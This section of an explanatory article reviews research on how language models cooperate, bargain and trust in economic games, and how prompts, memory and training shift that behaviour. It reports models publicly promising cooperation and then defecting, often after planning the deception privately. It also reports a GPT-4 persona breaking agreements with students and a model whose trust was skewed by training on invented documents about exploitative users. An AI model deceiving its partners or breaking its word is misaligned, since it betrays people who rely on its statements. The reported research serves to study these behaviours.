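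Newer models can also adjust how much they cooperate to how fairly their partner plays. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against programs that followed either a generous or an extortionate strategy. The models cooperated in 91% of rounds with the generous programs and 18% with the extortionate ones. The German students cooperated with similar extortionate programs about twice as often as the models did, so these models seem harder to extort than people.

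They also cooperated more with partners described as cooperative than with those described as competitive, averaging 62% and 42% respectively across both strategies.

In the last round with a generous partner, Claude always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation but was less consistent if the partner had a bad one. Mutual cooperation earned each player 5 points, while a lone defector got 7 and the cooperator got 2. Someone who cooperated with GPT-5.2 throughout would therefore lose 3 points at the end of a game worth 100. The loss would be larger if the last round involved the most money, as when a buyer pays a deposit first and the balance later.

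Older models sometimes failed to cooperate even when cooperation was in their interest. De Melo and colleagues also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does. The older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the three newer models always cooperated. An older model's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore partly reflect mistakes about how the game works.

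Evidence on later models is thinner. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 on choices where they could give something up to benefit a counterpart. In some settings, GPT-5.6 Sol was willing to accept its own discontinuation so that its counterpart would receive 10,000 extra credits. It was much less willing to give anything up in a setting called "repeated evaluation", so repetition doesn't always make a model more generous. However, these choices are very different from bargaining with a customer.

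### Announcing one thing and doing another

Models can also promise to cooperate and then defect. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Groups of five played ten rounds of six games. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then chose its action, which did not have to match the announcement.

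In the Diner's Dilemma, five players split a restaurant bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. Each player gets 3 points if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. If only one player orders the expensive dish, that player gets 6.8 points and the others get 1.8 each. Ordering the expensive dish always earns a player more points, so each player gains by persuading the others to order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one.

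How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. These rates come from groups in which all five players were copies of the same model:

| Model | Kept its word more often | Broke its word more often |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Weakest Link (broken 15.3% of the time) | Diner's Dilemma (96.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Weakest Link (0%) | Volunteer's Dilemma (61.9%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Tragedy of the Commons (10.2%) | El Farol Bar (98.6%) |

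In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes, so a player usually gains nothing by misleading the others. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, one player must make a sacrifice or everybody loses, so each player would like somebody else to make it.

A model can break its word without trying to cheat. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama broke its word 98.4% of the time by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. Its groups earned almost the full 3 points a round, while GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive dish every round and its groups earned 2.

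In mixed groups, Llama scored lower than the other models because it tended to order cheaply when they announced that they would, while GPT-5.2 and Claude ordered the expensive dish whatever Llama announced. A single Llama among four copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 0.82 points a round, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four copies of Claude, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Llama did worse when it heard all the other announcements before making its own, because it had more false statements to act on, and it didn't learn to protect itself over ten rounds.

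When one copy of Claude played four copies of GPT-5.2, both models at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. Within a few rounds, both were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but every player still got only 2 points. A machine's accurate statement helps a person predict what it will do, but doesn't guarantee that it will cooperate.

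In the games where models broke their word most, they had usually described the deception beforehand in their private plans. But the prompt instructed them to maximise their own outcome and to plan both an action and a public statement, which may have suggested that the two could differ. A written plan also may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates of how often deployed systems deceive.

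### What a model remembers

In Liu, Li and colleagues' *The Memory Curse* (2026), a longer history often eroded trust between language models, although a person who deals with a machine for months may expect it to build trust. Seven open models played four games against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. The researchers varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80.

Cooperation fell when models were given a longer history of past rounds in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it was given two rounds of history and 20.6% when it was given 80. In the trust game, Gemma 3 12B's cooperation fell from 51.2% to 9.5%. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more at every history length.

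The likely explanation is that a single defection stays visible for many rounds and keeps prompting retaliation. When the researchers replaced the real history with an equally long but cooperative one, much of the cooperation returned, so length alone didn't explain the drop. When 80 rounds were visible, training one model on examples of reasoning about future rewards also raised its cooperation by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game.

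Some of this harshness may come from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In *Coopshift* (2026), Liu, Du and colleagues compared seven families of small open models at successive stages of training. Before this training, showing the models 40 past rounds instead of two reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point. The drop was about 8 points after the models had learned to follow instructions from examples, and about 11 points after further training on preferences or rewards.

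These results come from small models playing copies of themselves, where one copy's retaliation sets off the other's. A forgiving human opponent might end the cycle. But a bot with a complete record could treat a customer who once missed a payment worse than a bot that sees only their recent dealings would. GPT-5.2's games with British students lasted five rounds on average, which is too short to test whether its cooperation would survive a long history.

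### What a model has read about its users

Training can also change how much a model trusts people, even if nobody tells it to trust them less. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum posts about people who use AI. One set described users who mostly wanted to help others, and another described users who mostly wanted to exploit others.

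The models then played the truster in a trust game with $10 to send. The researchers sometimes showed them a record of ten past exchanges in which the other player had either returned a good share or kept nearly everything:

| Other player | Record | Sent after reading about helpful users | Sent after reading about exploitative users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Good | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| An AI user | Good | $8.6 | $3.7 |
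| A person | Bad | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| A random device | Bad | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The model that had read about exploitative users sent almost nothing to a person with a bad record but $7.2 to a device with the same record, so it did not simply tend to keep its money. It also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless everyday requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models.

In another test, groups of five models shared a resource that would run out if they took too much. Adding one model trained on exploitative users to four ordinary ones caused all 15 groups to exhaust the resource within a simulated year. When the added model was trained on helpful users instead, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year.

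Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiments with another open model, OLMo. It also sent an unfamiliar person more money after reading about helpful users ($3.4 against $1.1), but it predicted slightly less money back, so a higher expected return can't explain why it sent more. As with people, a model's behavior doesn't always match its predictions.

The models' beliefs shifted even when documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training text. AI companies publish reports of real misuse, which may enter the training data of later models. But the trust game measured how much a model trusts people, which doesn't show whether it would betray people who trust it.

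### The owner chooses the aim

A customer who has found a model fair in one setting can't assume that a shop's chatbot built on the same model will be fair too, because the shop can add a prompt that the customer never sees.

Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, measured how much a short role description changed GPT-3.5's play. The roles included selfish ones such as "a shrewd businessperson", competitive ones such as "a ruthless equities trader", and altruistic ones such as "a selfless philanthropist". The control prompts were neutral, such as "You are a helpful assistant", or blank. The model played six-round prisoner's dilemmas against four kinds of simulated partner, and the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money and the other has no say.

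| Role | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Share given away in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The role mattered most in the dictator game, where the other player couldn't retaliate. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated a third of the time even in the competitive roles. GPT-3.5 is now old, and the role descriptions never mentioned the payoffs, so these figures are a poor guide to how much a determined owner could change a current model's behavior.

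Assigning a role to a model doesn't always have the intended effect. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave 20 invented life stories to four small open models, which then played 15-round games against GPT-4.1 mini. In each round, each player chose to split or steal, with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Both split in about 74% of rounds, and one player exploited the other in fewer than 11%.

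Models playing analytical and self-interested characters exploited their partner most. But two of the models, phi4 and Ministral 3, nearly always cooperated whichever character they had, including a car salesman who thinks only of his own profit. Still, a life story is a weak way to control a bot, and a shop that wanted a selfish one could state the goal directly or choose a model that followed the role more closely.

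Direct instructions also work on newer models. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) required both cooperative and selfish players for a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans up. It produced both from the same model, GPT-6-Luna, by changing one item in the prompt. The selfish version's prompt asked it only to look after its own interests and did not forbid it to clean.

A prompt can also have this effect when the partners are people. In Wang, Song and colleagues' experiment in China, GPT-4 broke most of its agreements with students when its prompt made it selfish, though nobody had told it to break promises.

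An owner also has reasons not to make a bot too kind. In Phelps and Russell's experiment, the altruistic roles on the latest version of GPT-3.5 cooperated at least 75% of the time, even with partners who always defected. With that experiment's payoffs, a partner who always defected against such a bot would average at least $6 a round, compared with $5 from steady mutual cooperation. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) reports that a model forgave more, retaliated less and became easier to exploit after researchers adjusted its internal activity to make it more agreeable. A shop that found customers taking advantage of its bot would probably make it tougher, which would affect honest customers too.

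### From machine partners to human ones

Most of these tests had models play other models or fixed programs, because that is much cheaper than recruiting people. GPT-5.2 is one of the few models that researchers have also tested with people:

| Game | Partner | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Single games, told to maximise its own points | Other models | Nearly always defected |
| Prisoner's dilemma with no known last round | People | Usually opened with cooperation and rarely defected first |
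| Prisoner's dilemma with 20 rounds | Generous program | Mostly cooperated, but defected in the last round |
| Diner's Dilemma, told to maximise its own outcome | Copies of itself | Ordered the expensive dish after usually announcing the cheap one |

One explanation that fits all four rows is that GPT-5.2 cooperated when defecting would have lost it a particular partner's future cooperation, and defected when it wouldn't. In a group of five, a player can punish a defector only by ordering the expensive dish, which raises everyone's bill. If this explanation is right, tests between models are a reasonable guide to how a model will respond to the same incentives when playing people.

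Games against programs and other models are a poorer guide to how often a model will cooperate with people, because people play differently. People exploit cooperative machines, and a model that retaliates will then cooperate less with them than it did with a generous program. People also talk, forgive and reject unfair offers. GPT-5.4 offered the Osaka students more than a purely selfish responder would need to accept. This may reflect a preference for fairness, or a prediction that they would reject a lower offer.

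Models can also change their play when they know their partner is human, as Kim found in the guessing game. No experiment in the table had GPT-5.2 play the same game, with the same prompt, against both people and models, so researchers can't tell whether it kept its promises to the British students because they were human or because they could retaliate.
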